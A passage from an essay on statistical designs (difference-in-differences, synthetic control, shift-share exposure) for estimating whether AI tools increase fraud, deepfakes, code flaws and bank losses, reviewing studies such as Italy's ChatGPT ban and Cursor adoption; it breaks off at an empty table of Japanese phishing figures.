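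The check also covers only the months before the ban, while the parallel trends assumption has to hold after the ban begins. A tax deadline or a strike in Italy that April would not have shown up in the February figures.

The end of the ban provides a better test. Italian productivity returned to about its earlier level once ChatGPT was back, so any other cause would have had to start and stop at about the same times as the ban. But another result is harder to reconcile with this account. Code reviews and discussions did not change significantly during the ban but rose to 9.6 percent above their pre-ban level afterward, even though developers had the same access to ChatGPT in May as in February. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that developers spent time saved by ChatGPT on helping each other. Italy and the comparison countries may equally have been diverging for reasons unrelated to AI.

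### Thousands of users but one country

Both Italian studies have tens of thousands of users, but only one country lost ChatGPT. Their standard errors allow for the fact that one person's good and bad days tend to come together. They don't allow for anything that affects all Italians, or all Spaniards, at once. In most of Spain, for example, the Thursday before Easter is a public holiday, and in 2023 it was the last day of Kreitmeir and Raschky's comparison. (They got similar results when they left Spain out.)

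Suppose national influences of this kind typically move a country's output by 3 percent from one period to the next. A comparison of Italy with the average of two other countries would then have a standard error of at least 3 × √(1 + 1/2), or 3.7 percent, however many developers it includes. Combining this with the standard error of about 2.2 percent that Bonabi and colleagues report gives 4.3 percent. A fall of 6.4 percent would then be only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the minimum detectable effect would rise from about 6 to 12 percent.

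If researchers compare Italy with three other countries and Italy's output changes the most, they have learned little, because luck alone would put Italy first one time in four. The true chance of such a large change happening by luck might be 1 percent or 5 percent, but three countries are too few to estimate it. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis for two periods without a ban, the preceding week and the week before Easter 2022, and found nothing like their main results. That makes a fluke less likely, but they ran only two such checks.

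Long series create a similar problem, because each year's figures resemble the previous year's. *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan, 2004) tested this by adding imaginary laws, in randomly chosen states, to 21 years of data on American women's wages. A sound method would find a significant effect of these laws about 5 percent of the time. The usual standard errors led to a significant effect in up to 45 percent of trials, because the formula treated each year as independent evidence. Treating each state's whole history as one cluster of related observations largely fixed the problem with 50 states, but not with only a few. A researcher who compares fraud in a few countries over many years could therefore easily find an effect of AI where there is none.

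### What the ban could reveal about fraud

These studies measured developers' work, and another study, described by WashU, measured Italian firms' share prices. A researcher could apply the same design to fraud reports in Italy and France, but the result would be much harder to interpret.

Some people got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than this comparison predicted. Over the week, about 9 percent more people than expected used Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to a network that hides its users' locations. These figures don't measure how many people got back into ChatGPT. Fraudsters probably found it easier than most to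 regain access, since many already hide their location.

The larger difficulty is that the ban restricted only people in Italy, so a gang in another country could still use ChatGPT throughout April to write scam messages in Italian.

In a hypothetical case, Italy has 12,000 frauds a month and would have 10,000 if criminals did not use ChatGPT. Offenders in Italy commit 30 percent of the extra 2,000, and half of these offenders get round the ban. The ban therefore prevents 2,000 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 300 frauds, which is 2.5 percent of the total. A researcher measures how fraud changed from the month before the ban to the month of the ban, in Italy and in a country with as much fraud, and compares the two changes. Even if all frauds are independent, the standard error is √(4 × 12,000), or about 220 frauds, and the minimum detectable effect is about 610. The study would probably miss the ban's effect,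 even though ChatGPT has raised fraud by a fifth.

For the ban to prevent 610 frauds, ChatGPT would have to be adding about 4,100 a month, an increase of roughly half over the baseline. If the two countries' totals also tend to drift apart by 5 percent in a month, the minimum detectable effect is about 1,800 frauds. This design could then reliably detect ChatGPT's contribution only if ChatGPT were responsible for almost all fraud in Italy.

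Other features of the ban would distort the estimate further. Criminals in Italy also defraud people in France, so the ban could reduce fraud in the comparison country too. Such a spillover, an effect on people the study counts as untreated, would hide part of the ban's effect. Potential victims also lost ChatGPT, and some might have asked it whether a message was genuine. Investment and romance scams can take months, so a victim who paid in April may have received the first message in January.

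Researchers could learn more from a national ban about harms in which offender and victim live near each other, such as fake sexual images that pupils make of their classmates. Even then, four weeks is a short time for counting rare events.

### Software projects that adopt AI at different times

Studies of AI coding tools have more cases to compare, because hundreds of software projects have adopted the tools on known dates. These studies measure code quality rather than harm itself, but many attackers exploit flaws in code.

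Different adoption dates are useful because an event that coincides with one project's adoption is unlikely to coincide with every project's. Different dates can also bias the usual regression. Suppose projects A and B each have 100 flaws in January. A adopts an AI tool in February and B in March, and the tool adds 10 flaws in its first month and 20 more in its second.

| | January | February | March |
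|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Project B | 100 | 100 | 110 |

From January to February, A gains 10 flaws and B gains none, which correctly gives an effect of +10. From February to March, B adopts the tool and gains 10 flaws, but A gains 20 because the tool's effect there is still growing. Using A as the comparison therefore gives an effect of −10, as if the tool had removed flaws from B. Two-way fixed effects averages the two results and gives an estimate of zero, although the tool made both projects worse.

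Newer methods avoid using projects that already have the tool as the comparison group. One, the imputation estimator, fits the regression only to data from months when a project did not have the tool. It then predicts what each adopting project's figures would have been without the tool and subtracts the prediction from the actual figures.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this estimator to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It matched 806 GitHub projects that added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 to similar projects without one. Every month, separate software issued warnings about possible problems in each project's code and measured its complexity, or how hard it was to follow. After adoption, warnings rose by 30 percent and complexity by 42 percent. Projects also produced more code, but only for the first two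 months.

The appendix to the paper makes these results look less secure. It compares the main estimates with those from two-way fixed effects and from a third method, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averages:

| Method | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation | +30% | +42% |
| Two-way fixed effects | +18% | +26% |
| Separate estimate for each month's adopters | −10% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

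He and colleagues point out that the third method has little power here, since many months had fewer than 100 adopters. But low power does not fully explain the disagreement, because the method's 95 percent intervals, −30 to +14 percent for warnings and −23 to +20 percent for complexity, both exclude the main results. Another difference is that the imputation estimator adjusts for the amount of code and the number of contributors in every month, including months after adoption, when Cursor may already have changed them. He and colleagues say they cannot resolve the disagreement and advise caution about the findings on quality.

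It is also unclear how much of the increase in warnings reflects worse code. In a separate model that held project size and the previous month's warnings constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by 9 percent. Projects that used Cursor seem to have had more warnings mainly because they had more code. Most of the warnings were about things like naming and tidiness. New security warnings did rise from about 1.8 to 3.8 per project per month, but these figures come from a convenience sample without a comparison group.

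Results can differ greatly depending on whether researchers count harms in total or relative to the amount of code. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) studied structural flaws in 151 Java projects, such as parts of a program that depend on each other in a circle. After projects adopted AI agents, flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7 percent, but the total number of flaws barely changed (+1.1 percent) while the amount of code grew by 12.8 percent. Larsen and Moghaddam conclude that the architecture had not improved. Their estimate of the change in total flaws is also imprecise, since its *p*-value of 0.82 implies an interval from about −8 to +11 percent.

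In a larger study of coding agents, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) dated adoption by the first agent-written contribution and found about 18 percent more warnings and 39 percent more complexity afterwards. Its weakness is that, in projects that had used AI editors before, complexity was already significantly higher than in the comparison group two months before that contribution. Either some projects had started using agents before the recorded date, or the groups were diverging anyway. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning, though they see no sustained trend.

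In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided the same projects by whether they had stored written instructions for their AI tools alongside the code. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53 percent in those without instructions and by 27 percent in those with them. The instructions may help, but teams that write them may also be more careful. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test.

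All of these comparisons become harder as AI spreads, because developers can use a chatbot without leaving any trace in a project. If a share *c* of the comparison group secretly uses AI with the same effect, then

observed effect = true effect × (1 − *c*)

Larsen and Moghaddam put *c* at about 9 percent, which would reduce the measured effect only slightly. If *c* were 60 percent, a true increase of 30 percent would look like one of about 12 percent, and the study would need over six times as many projects to detect it with the same power. Because many developers already used other AI tools in 2024 and 2025, He and colleagues describe their result as the effect of Cursor compared with ordinary practice in those years.

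### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Difference-in-differences can detect a diffuse harm under the right conditions. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before it admitted the general public in September 2006. At first, people could join only with an email address from a college on its list. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, collected the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges and combined them with a national survey of students' health.

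After Facebook arrived at a college, students' scores on an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations relative to scores at colleges that did not have it yet. Several methods designed for staggered adoption gave similar results. The change was small, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. No doctor could have identified it in an individual patient, and a count of "Facebook-related" cases would have been meaningless.

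The study worked because a college email address determined who could join, so some students had Facebook while very similar students elsewhere did not. With hundreds of colleges, a local event at one could not decide the result. Most students joined soon after Facebook became available, so low take-up did not dilute the effect. The survey had asked students the same questions before Facebook existed, and their answers did not depend on anyone suspecting Facebook of causing harm. The harm fell largely on the users themselves, at the colleges where they had access.

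ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day, and criminals can use it to defraud people who have never used it. Italy's ban created a difference in access, but only between countries, for four weeks, and for offenders rather than victims.

Companies can create better conditions for comparison when they introduce AI for defence. A bank could switch on AI payment screening for one group of customers at a time, in random order, and compare their losses with those of customers still waiting. It would know when each group's screening began and how much each customer lost, but it would still have to watch for spillovers. If screening prevented 100 frauds in the first group, but criminals then committed 40 more against the unscreened customers, the comparison would give a figure of 140 frauds prevented when the true figure was 60.

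## Building a comparison from a weighted mix of other units

Difference-in-differences works only if the exposed group and the comparison group would have changed in step without the exposure. A researcher studying one country or one kind of fraud may find no single comparison group that meets this condition. Synthetic control uses a weighted average of several unaffected units instead. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced it in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. In *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021), Abadie argues that a weighted mix often matches better than any single unit in it, and that choosing the mix by formula is better than relying on researchers' informal sense of which places are alike.

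### From weights to an estimate

The researcher first chooses a donor pool, which is a set of units that the treatment did not affect. A computer then looks for the weights that best reproduce the treated unit's past, by making this sum as small as possible:

sum over past periods of (treated − *w*₁ × donor 1 − *w*₂ × donor 2 − …)²

The weights can't be negative and have to add up to one. Applying the same weights to the donors' later figures gives a prediction of what the treated unit's figures would have been without the treatment. The estimated effect is the gap between the actual figures and the predicted ones.

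In an invented case, a country gets an AI tool in the third period and two others do not:

| Fraud reports per 100,000 people | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated country | 100 | 110 | 125 |
| Donor A | 90 | 100 | 108 |
| Donor B | 120 | 130 | 141 |
| Two thirds A, one third B | 100 | 110 | 119 |

The mix matches the treated country exactly in the first two periods and predicts 119 for the third, so the tool's estimated effect is 6 extra reports. Because of the limits on the weights, the prediction must lie between the donors' figures, 108 and 141. A regression can give some donors negative weights, and so can predict a figure outside the range observed among the donors.

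### When a perfect match is an accident

Two matched periods are far too few. Suppose a third donor, C, had 100, 110 and 130 reports. Putting all the weight on C also matches the past perfectly, but it predicts 130, so the tool now seems to have prevented 5 reports. Blends of the two solutions match just as well and can give any answer in between.

A longer pre-treatment record rules out most coincidental matches, because donors that respond to different influences eventually diverge. Having more donors makes such matches more likely. With 50 donors and 12 months of data, a computer can often find a mix that reproduces even the treated unit's random ups and downs, which will not recur. Researchers can check for this overfitting by choosing the weights using the first part of the record and testing how well they predict the rest.

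Sometimes no mix fits. If the treated country had started with 150 reports, no weighted average of 90 and 120 could have matched it. A gap after the treatment would then be weak evidence of an effect, because there was already a gap before it.

### Placebo tests and the smallest possible p-value

To judge whether a gap of 6 is unusual, researchers repeat the procedure on each donor as if it had received the treatment. These placebo gaps show how large prediction errors can be without a treatment. Because the weighted mix matches some donors poorly even before the treatment date, researchers usually divide each unit's average squared gap after that date by its average squared gap before it. The *p*-value is the share of all units, including the treated one, with a ratio at least as large as the treated unit's.

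With *J* donors, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*J* + 1). In the invented case with donors A and B, the *p*-value could not be lower than 1/3, even if fraud had increased tenfold. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 donors.

Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, point out that even the original Basque study, with 17 regions, had too few units for its *p*-value to reach 0.05. Some researchers declare a result significant whenever the treated unit ranks first, but with ten units that gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time. Lei and Sudijono propose leaving out two units at a time, which produces many more comparisons and a finer scale of *p*-values. In their simulations, this test could detect large effects where the ordinary placebo test had no power, usually without extra false alarms.

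Both tests assume that every unit was equally likely to be the affected one. That is not true of AI's effect on crime, since AI helps most with crimes that involve a lot of writing or talking. If such crimes are also more volatile than others, they will rank first too often. Lei and Sudijono checked how much the equal-chance assumption matters for a well-known study of California's 1988 tobacco law. The result was significant, but it might not have been if some states had been more than about 1.4 times as likely to pass such a law as they would be if all states had an equal chance.

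With 19 donors, reaching the lowest possible p-value of 0.05 requires a large effect, because the treated unit's gap must be larger than all 19 placebo gaps. If the gaps follow a bell curve with the same spread for every unit, the true effect must be about 3.1 times the standard deviation of the placebo gaps to have an 80 percent chance of reaching that p-value, compared with the usual multiplier of 2.8.

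### Two extensions

*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that helps when the treated unit is outside the donors' range. It weights the donors so that their combined past trend is parallel to the treated unit's, even if their levels differ. It also gives more weight to the past periods that best predict the donors' later figures, then runs an ordinary difference-in-differences on the weighted data. For example, if the treated country had 150, 160 and 175 reports in the three periods, its level would be far above both donors', but reports in all three countries would have risen by 10 in the second period. In the third, reports would have risen by 15 in the treated country, 8 in A and 11 in B, so the estimated effect would be between 4 and 7, depending on the donors' weights.

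Arkhangelsky and colleagues compared three methods on the California law, using cigarette sales in 39 states from 1970 to 2000. The last column applies the rule of 2.8 standard errors.

| Method | Effect on packs sold per person per year | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 | 46 |
| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 | 22 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 | 21 |

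Weighting the states more than halved the minimum detectable effect. The choice of method also changed the result. Arkhangelsky and colleagues argue that when synthetic control and synthetic difference-in-differences disagree, the second is often more credible. Here the second method's estimate is less than two standard errors from zero, even with 19 years of earlier data and a clear start date.

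Generalised synthetic control instead uses the untreated units to estimate a few shared influences, such as a boom in online shopping, and then estimates how strongly the treated unit responds to each. This allows for a treated unit that reacts more strongly than any average of the untreated units would. Kreitmeir and Raschky used this method to estimate how Italians got around the ChatGPT ban. They had only about three weeks of working days before the ban, which is very little data for estimating how Italy responds to the shared influences.

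### Donors for a worldwide release

Few countries lack ChatGPT, and those few would make poor donors. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the places where it was unavailable. These countries' crime records are hard to compare with American or European ones, and criminals there can use a VPN or another model. Researchers therefore need donors other than countries.

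Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used a weighted mix of words in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* to test whether ChatGPT had changed how people talk. The treated words were ones that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", and the donors were words that it uses about as often as people do. For each treated word, they excluded the 20 words closest to it in meaning, since someone who starts saying "delve" may say "explore" less. From the rest, they took the 100 whose popularity had followed the most similar path over the previous six years. They smoothed the monthly figures before choosing the weights so that the mix would not copy random noise.

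In unscripted science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44 percent more common than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95 percent interval of 22 to 63 percent. It ranked first against 100 placebos, which gave it a *p*-value of 1/101, the lowest possible with that many placebos. With ten donor words, the lowest possible value would have been 0.09. The researchers also looked for a change in the most ChatGPT-like words at 28 earlier dates and found none on average. They could not rule out that ChatGPT had also affected the donor words, so the 44 percent is an effect relative to those words.

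A study of crime could screen its donors in the same way, but it would have fewer to choose from, because there are only a few dozen recorded types of crime, compared with thousands of words. Crimes that need no text or conversation, such as card skimming, are obvious candidates. The main danger is that offenders switch between crimes. Suppose there are 1,000 phone scams and 1,000 card-skimming cases a month, and a new AI tool leads some criminals to switch from skimming to phone scams. Phone scams rise to 1,100 and skimming falls to 900. A researcher who uses skimming as the donor would estimate 200 extra scams, although the total number of crimes has not changed. One warning sign is a dip in the donor just after the tool's release that does not appear in crimes with different offenders. The researcher can also repeat the analysis on the two crimes added together.

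If AI also increases the donor crimes, the method usually underestimates AI's effect. For example, if AI raises phone scams by 30 percent and the donor crimes by 10 percent, the method finds an increase of only about 18 percent (1.30/1.10).

Scams in a language that a model writes badly could serve as donors for scams in English. Researchers could run AI detectors on messages in each language and drop any language in which the AI-written share has risen. Newer models write many languages well, so this works better for models released in 2023 than for later ones. Other platforms could also be donors if researchers can show that offenders did not move between them. A period of restricted access, such as the Italian ban, lets researchers compare periods but adds no donors, and people who evade the restriction weaken the comparison.

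### Deepfakes after a law and a shutdown

A search found no synthetic-control study of how an AI release affected fraud, scams, cybercrime or misinformation. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) uses synthetic difference-in-differences, but its outcome is programmers' activity on GitHub. The search found one study of an AI-related harm, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), but it measures the effect of a law and a website's closure.

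On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other sites for 48 weeks and used each site's other pornographic categories as donors. They didn't name two of the sites, to avoid sending them visitors.

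| Site and category | Extra posts per week | *p*-value | Lowest possible *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes and fakes | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count the 4chan result as significant because it has the lowest *p*-value their donors allow. It is not significant by the usual standard, and with these donors no increase could have been. But three of the five categories ranked first on their sites, which would be very unlikely if nothing had changed. There is good evidence that posting on these sites did not fall.

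The reason for the increase is less clear. On site A, posts began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the law or reacted to a British law with a 16 March deadline. Better image generators could also have caused the divergence, since they would add to deepfakes much more than to the donor categories.

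Users moving from MrDeepfakes probably explain only part of the growth. That site had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while site A alone gained 737 a week. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier towards the end, much of the growth must have come from elsewhere.

The same donors could help measure AI's contribution. A researcher would set the treatment date at the release of a popular image generator and need records from well before then.

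### A design for tech-support scams

In a tech-support scam, a criminal poses as a technician and persuades the victim to give up control of their computer. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) expects AI agents to make this easier, because people who routinely let an agent operate their device will find such a request less strange. A researcher could test this using the date when a major company first offers such an agent for free, chosen before looking at the figures.

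Money lost is a poor outcome for the test. According to the Consumer Federation of America, reported losses from these scams grew by about 15 percent in 2023 and then by 58 percent in 2024, from $924 million to $1.46 billion. Monthly numbers of victims are less sensitive to a few huge cases. The researcher would need:

- at least three years of monthly complaints before the release and one year after it, dated by when the criminal first made contact
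- at least 19 donor crimes from the same complaints body, with unchanged definitions
- descriptions of a sample of cases, to check whether AI or remote access to devices played a part in the donor crimes
- some way of linking offenders across crimes, such as shared phone numbers or bank accounts, to detect switching

The researcher should choose weights using the first two years of pre-release data, then test them by measuring how far the predictions for the third year miss. Finding 19 suitable donors may be the hardest part. Splitting five crimes by state would produce plenty of series, but series for the same crime tend to rise and fall together, so they would not count as independent donors.

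The minimum detectable effect depends on how much monthly noise remains after matching. If each month's gap has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, the 12 months after the release are worth about 4.5 independent months, and the 36 before it about 12.5. Subtracting the average earlier gap from the average later one then gives

standard error = monthly noise × √(1/4.5 + 1/12.5) ≈ 0.55 × monthly noise

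Multiplying by 3.1, for a placebo test with 19 donors, and converting from logarithms gives these results:

| Monthly noise left after matching | Minimum detectable increase in victims |
|---|---|
| 6% | 11% |
| 12% | 23% |
| 24% | 51% |

Nobody has published the noise figure for this crime, but 12 percent is a reasonable guess for planning. If losses rose in proportion to the number of victims, a 23 percent increase on the 2024 figure would be about $330 million. That is 2 percent of all losses reported to the FBI that year, which is far too small to see in the national total.

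Slow adoption would make the effect harder to detect. If AI's effect grew steadily from nothing to 30 percent over the first year, that year's average effect would be only 15 percent, so the researcher should plan to measure the second year too. Contaminated donors would also make the effect harder to detect. If AI increased the donor crimes by 10 percent, tech-support scams would have to rise by about 35 percent before the study could be expected to detect the effect.

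## Comparing units by how exposed they are to AI

The comparisons described so far work best with a group unaffected by AI, and such groups are becoming rare. An exposure design doesn't need one. Researchers score each unit by how strongly AI could affect it, then check whether harm rose more in units with higher scores. The units can be banks, occupations, types of crime or communities that speak different languages.

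The exposure score has to use data from before AI spread. If researchers scored banks by their AI spending in 2025, a bank that lost money to voice-cloning scams in 2024 and then bought detection software would get a high score because of its losses.

### From a score to an estimate

The usual regression is

harm in unit *i* in period *t* = αᵢ + λₜ + β × (*exposure*ᵢ × *after*ₜ) + error

This is the difference-in-differences equation, except that the exposure score times *after*ₜ replaces the yes-or-no term for having AI. The variable *after*ₜ is 0 before the AI arrives and 1 from then on. β is the extra change in harm for each additional point of exposure.

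Researchers often build the score with a shift-share formula, which multiplies local shares by common shocks:

*exposure*ᵢ = sum over kinds *k* of (*share*ᵢₖ × *shift*ₖ)

Suppose a new model can do 40 percent of the work in written scams, 10 percent in phone scams and none in card skimming. These percentages are the shifts, and they are the same in every region. The shares are each region's mix of fraud before the model came out.

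| | Written scams | Phone scams | Card skimming | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work the model can do | 40% | 10% | 0% | |
| Share of fraud in the north | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 23 |
| Share of fraud in the south | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 11 |

If fraud then rises by 12 percent in the north and 8 percent in the south, β is 4/12, or a third of a percentage point for each point of exposure.

Economists have identified two sets of conditions under which β is a causal effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020) rely on the shares. Their approach again requires parallel trends, meaning that regions with different mixes of fraud would have changed alike without the model. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) describes this version as a difference-in-differences in which all units get the same treatment in different doses. The assumption fails if, for example, the north has more written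 scams because its residents are moving their daily activities online faster.

Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018), rely on the shifts instead. The shares can then be related to other trends, but the shifts must be as good as random, and there must be many of them, without a few dominating the rest. Shifts caused by AI rarely meet these conditions. There are only a few dozen recorded types of crime, and AI improved fastest at writing, which criminals were already using more as their victims moved online. The release of one chatbot is a single shift. Most exposure studies of AI and crime would therefore have to argue that their shares are unrelated to other trends.

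### Banks that employ AI specialists

*AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) compares large American banking groups by how many AI specialists they employed. Operational losses are what a bank loses through fraud, lawsuits, system failures and mistakes, as opposed to bad loans. Large banks report these losses to the Federal Reserve in confidence, so the data include many that the press never reported. The study covers 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 from 36 groups between 2010 and 2018, added up by quarter to give 852 observations.

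They took the number of AI specialists from a study that had searched a large résumé database for AI-related job titles, descriptions, patents, publications and awards. The average share of AI staff was 0.065, apparently a percentage, which would mean about one employee in 1,500.

Banks with one standard deviation more AI staff had 24 percent higher losses in the following year, or about $12 million a quarter for the median bank. *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?*, Mihov and McLemore's summary of their study, reports a 4 percent rise in losses for 10 percent more AI investment, but the coefficient in the paper implies a rise of only about 1.5 percent for a bank with an average share of AI staff.

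External fraud, meaning theft and deception by outsiders, accounts for a quarter of the estimated increase, and its estimate is clearly significant. McLemore and Mihov suggest that AI systems give attackers new ways in, but they had no data on how the frauds happened. They also name system failures and problems with clients as drivers of the increase. However, 40 percent of the estimated increase comes from internal fraud and processing errors, for which the estimates are not significant. They expected AI to have little to do with internal fraud, which would make it a useful check, but the estimate is nearly three quarters as large as the one for external fraud and much noisier, so the check is inconclusive.

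The study measures banks' use of AI, not criminals', and its data end four years before ChatGPT was released. It therefore cannot show whether chatbots have helped people defraud banks.

### Other explanations for the banks' losses

Banks that lose money may hire AI specialists to prevent further losses. McLemore and Mihov tested this by checking whether losses were already higher in the year before a bank added AI staff. They found no significant link and concluded that this rules out reverse causality. But the estimate was 16, about half of the 34 they found for staff added one to two years before the losses. Its *p*-value of 0.107 implies a standard error of about 10, so the true link would have to be about 28 for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. More convincingly, they also found that banks with high losses up to 2010 did not go on to add more AI staff than banks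 with low losses.

The study also used an instrument, a variable that should affect losses only through the number of AI specialists. This shift-share instrument is the share of a bank's science and engineering staff in 2010 who had graduated from universities already strong in AI research. Losses after 2010 cannot have changed where those people studied. With the instrument, the estimate doubles to about 49 percent per standard deviation.

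But the instrument has only one value per bank for all nine years, so the estimate rests on comparing 36 banks with each other. Banks that recruit from leading research universities may also do more complicated business, which loses more money when it goes wrong. The result remained significant after McLemore and Mihov controlled for ties to universities strong in other areas of computer science and for losses before 2010. When they controlled for the local labour market, the *p*-value rose to 0.07.

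Growing banks might both hire more specialists and lose more money. The regressions control for size and growth, and the link between hiring and losses remains when losses are divided by each bank's assets in early 2010. Adding a constant for each bank removes all permanent differences between banks and lowers the estimate from 24 percent to 16 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 30 percent. The minimum detectable effect is about 20 percent, even though these banks held 82 percent of the industry's assets.

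Better recording of losses could explain a rise in small frauds, but probably not most of the estimated increase. About 84 percent of that increase comes from the largest 1 percent of losses relative to a bank's size, which banks and their examiners would be unlikely to overlook. However, the result depends on some 2,000 very expensive events, so a few scandals at banks with many AI specialists could strongly affect it.

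The hardest explanation to rule out is that banks with more AI staff also differ in some other way that raises their losses, such as moving their business online quickly. Frame, McLemore and Mihov (2024), in *Financial Innovation and Risk*, found that banks with more financial patents also had higher operational losses. McLemore and Mihov control for patents, but not for the share of banking that customers do online.

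The direction of the effect may also differ between banks. For 17 of the groups, McLemore and Mihov had an index of the strength and independence of risk management. Among those above the median, each standard deviation increase in AI staff was associated with about 36 percent lower losses. The sample is small, and they had to assume that risk management did not change after 2013. Even so, an average effect of 24 percent could combine banks that AI harmed with banks that it protected. According to *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, shift-share designs perform poorly when effects differ like this.

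### The part of the effect that everyone shares

If criminals had used AI to raise fraud by 10 percent at every bank in the sample, McLemore and Mihov would not have detected the increase. Their regression has a separate term for each quarter, which absorbs any change that affects all banks equally. Every exposure design with such terms has this limitation.

In the example of the two regions, fraud rose by 12 percent in the north and 8 percent in the south, and the design identifies a difference of four points. If each region started with 10,000 cases, very different totals fit that result:

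| Growth without AI | AI's effect in the north | AI's effect in the south | Cases added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | +4 points | 0 | 400 |
| 2% | +10 points | +6 points | 1,600 |
| 15% | −3 points | −7 points | −1,000 |

In the last row, AI reduced fraud in both regions, for example because banks everywhere used it to block payments, but the reduction was smaller in the north. A researcher who reported that "AI increased fraud by 4 percent" would be wrong about both regions.

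Researchers can recover the missing part only by assuming something about units with no exposure. If AI's effect is proportional to the score, a region with a score of zero would still have had 4.3 percent more fraud. In that case, AI added 7.7 percentage points in the north and 3.7 in the south, or about 1,130 cases. This estimate holds only if AI has no effect on fraud where the score is zero. If AI also helped card skimmers sell stolen card numbers, a region where all fraud was card skimming would score zero but still be affected.

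The four-point difference can also overstate how much AI increased total fraud. If gangs in the south switched to victims in the north because AI made written scams pay better, some of the difference would be fraud that had moved north rather than new fraud.

### Errors in the scores

Nobody can measure exposure exactly. If the errors are random, they blur the difference between high and low scores and pull the estimate toward zero:

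estimated β = true β × variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Suppose researchers sort 100 regions into high- and low-exposure groups, and a fifth of the regions in each group belong in the other. If the average increase is 12 percent in regions with high exposure and 8 percent in those with low exposure, the "high" group's average is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 8, or 11.2 percent, and the "low" group's is 8.8 percent. The difference shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4, and detecting it with the same power takes almost three times as many regions.

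Errors can also push the estimate up. If experts give a crime a high score because they have read about recent cases involving AI, the score partly reflects how fast that crime has been growing. This is another reason to set the scores in advance.

Either possibility could explain the jump from 24 to 49 percent in the bank study. The résumé database covered about 64 percent of the American workforce, so the counts of AI staff contain errors. A good instrument corrects for random errors, and would produce a jump of this size if they made up half of the variance in the scores. The jump could also have occurred because banks with ties to leading universities had higher losses for reasons unrelated to AI.

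### Languages that used to protect people

Language is a promising way to score exposure to AI. Foreign criminals have long written bad Japanese, so readers could recognise their scams by the odd phrasing. If AI has removed that protection, scams should have grown more in Japanese, Finnish or Icelandic than in English, which many criminals already wrote well enough.

AI can write scam messages in Japanese. In *PhishLLM*, Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui prompted language models to produce realistic Japanese phishing emails. Japan's National Police Agency describes a confirmed case in its yearly report on online threats, *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026). A group in India that ran tech-support scams against Japanese people used generative AI to choose targets, create the fake warnings and translate them into Japanese.

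Security companies make much stronger claims. The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025) reports that 81.4 percent of the 240 million scam emails the email security firm Proofpoint analysed that month targeted Japanese speakers. A Proofpoint representative said that generative AI had enabled criminals to break through the language barrier. The percentage covers only emails that Proofpoint saw and had sender data for. The representative's explanation is a guess, and other details from Proofpoint count against it. The surge in scam emails aimed at Japan began around February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release. According to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, the same representative said that most of these scams used a single Chinese-language crime tool.

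*フィッシング詐欺の現状と対策* (Kato, 2026), a talk by a senior member of Japan's Council of Anti-Phishing, describes mass phishing mailings that reuse one text and change only the company's name. A gang that works this way needs good Japanese only once, so before AI it could have paid a fluent speaker for an afternoon's work.

### What the Japanese figures show

Kato also gives yearly figures for phishing reports and for two kinds of theft that often follow from phishing:

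| Year | Phishing reports | Card fraud (billion yen) | Online bank theft (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
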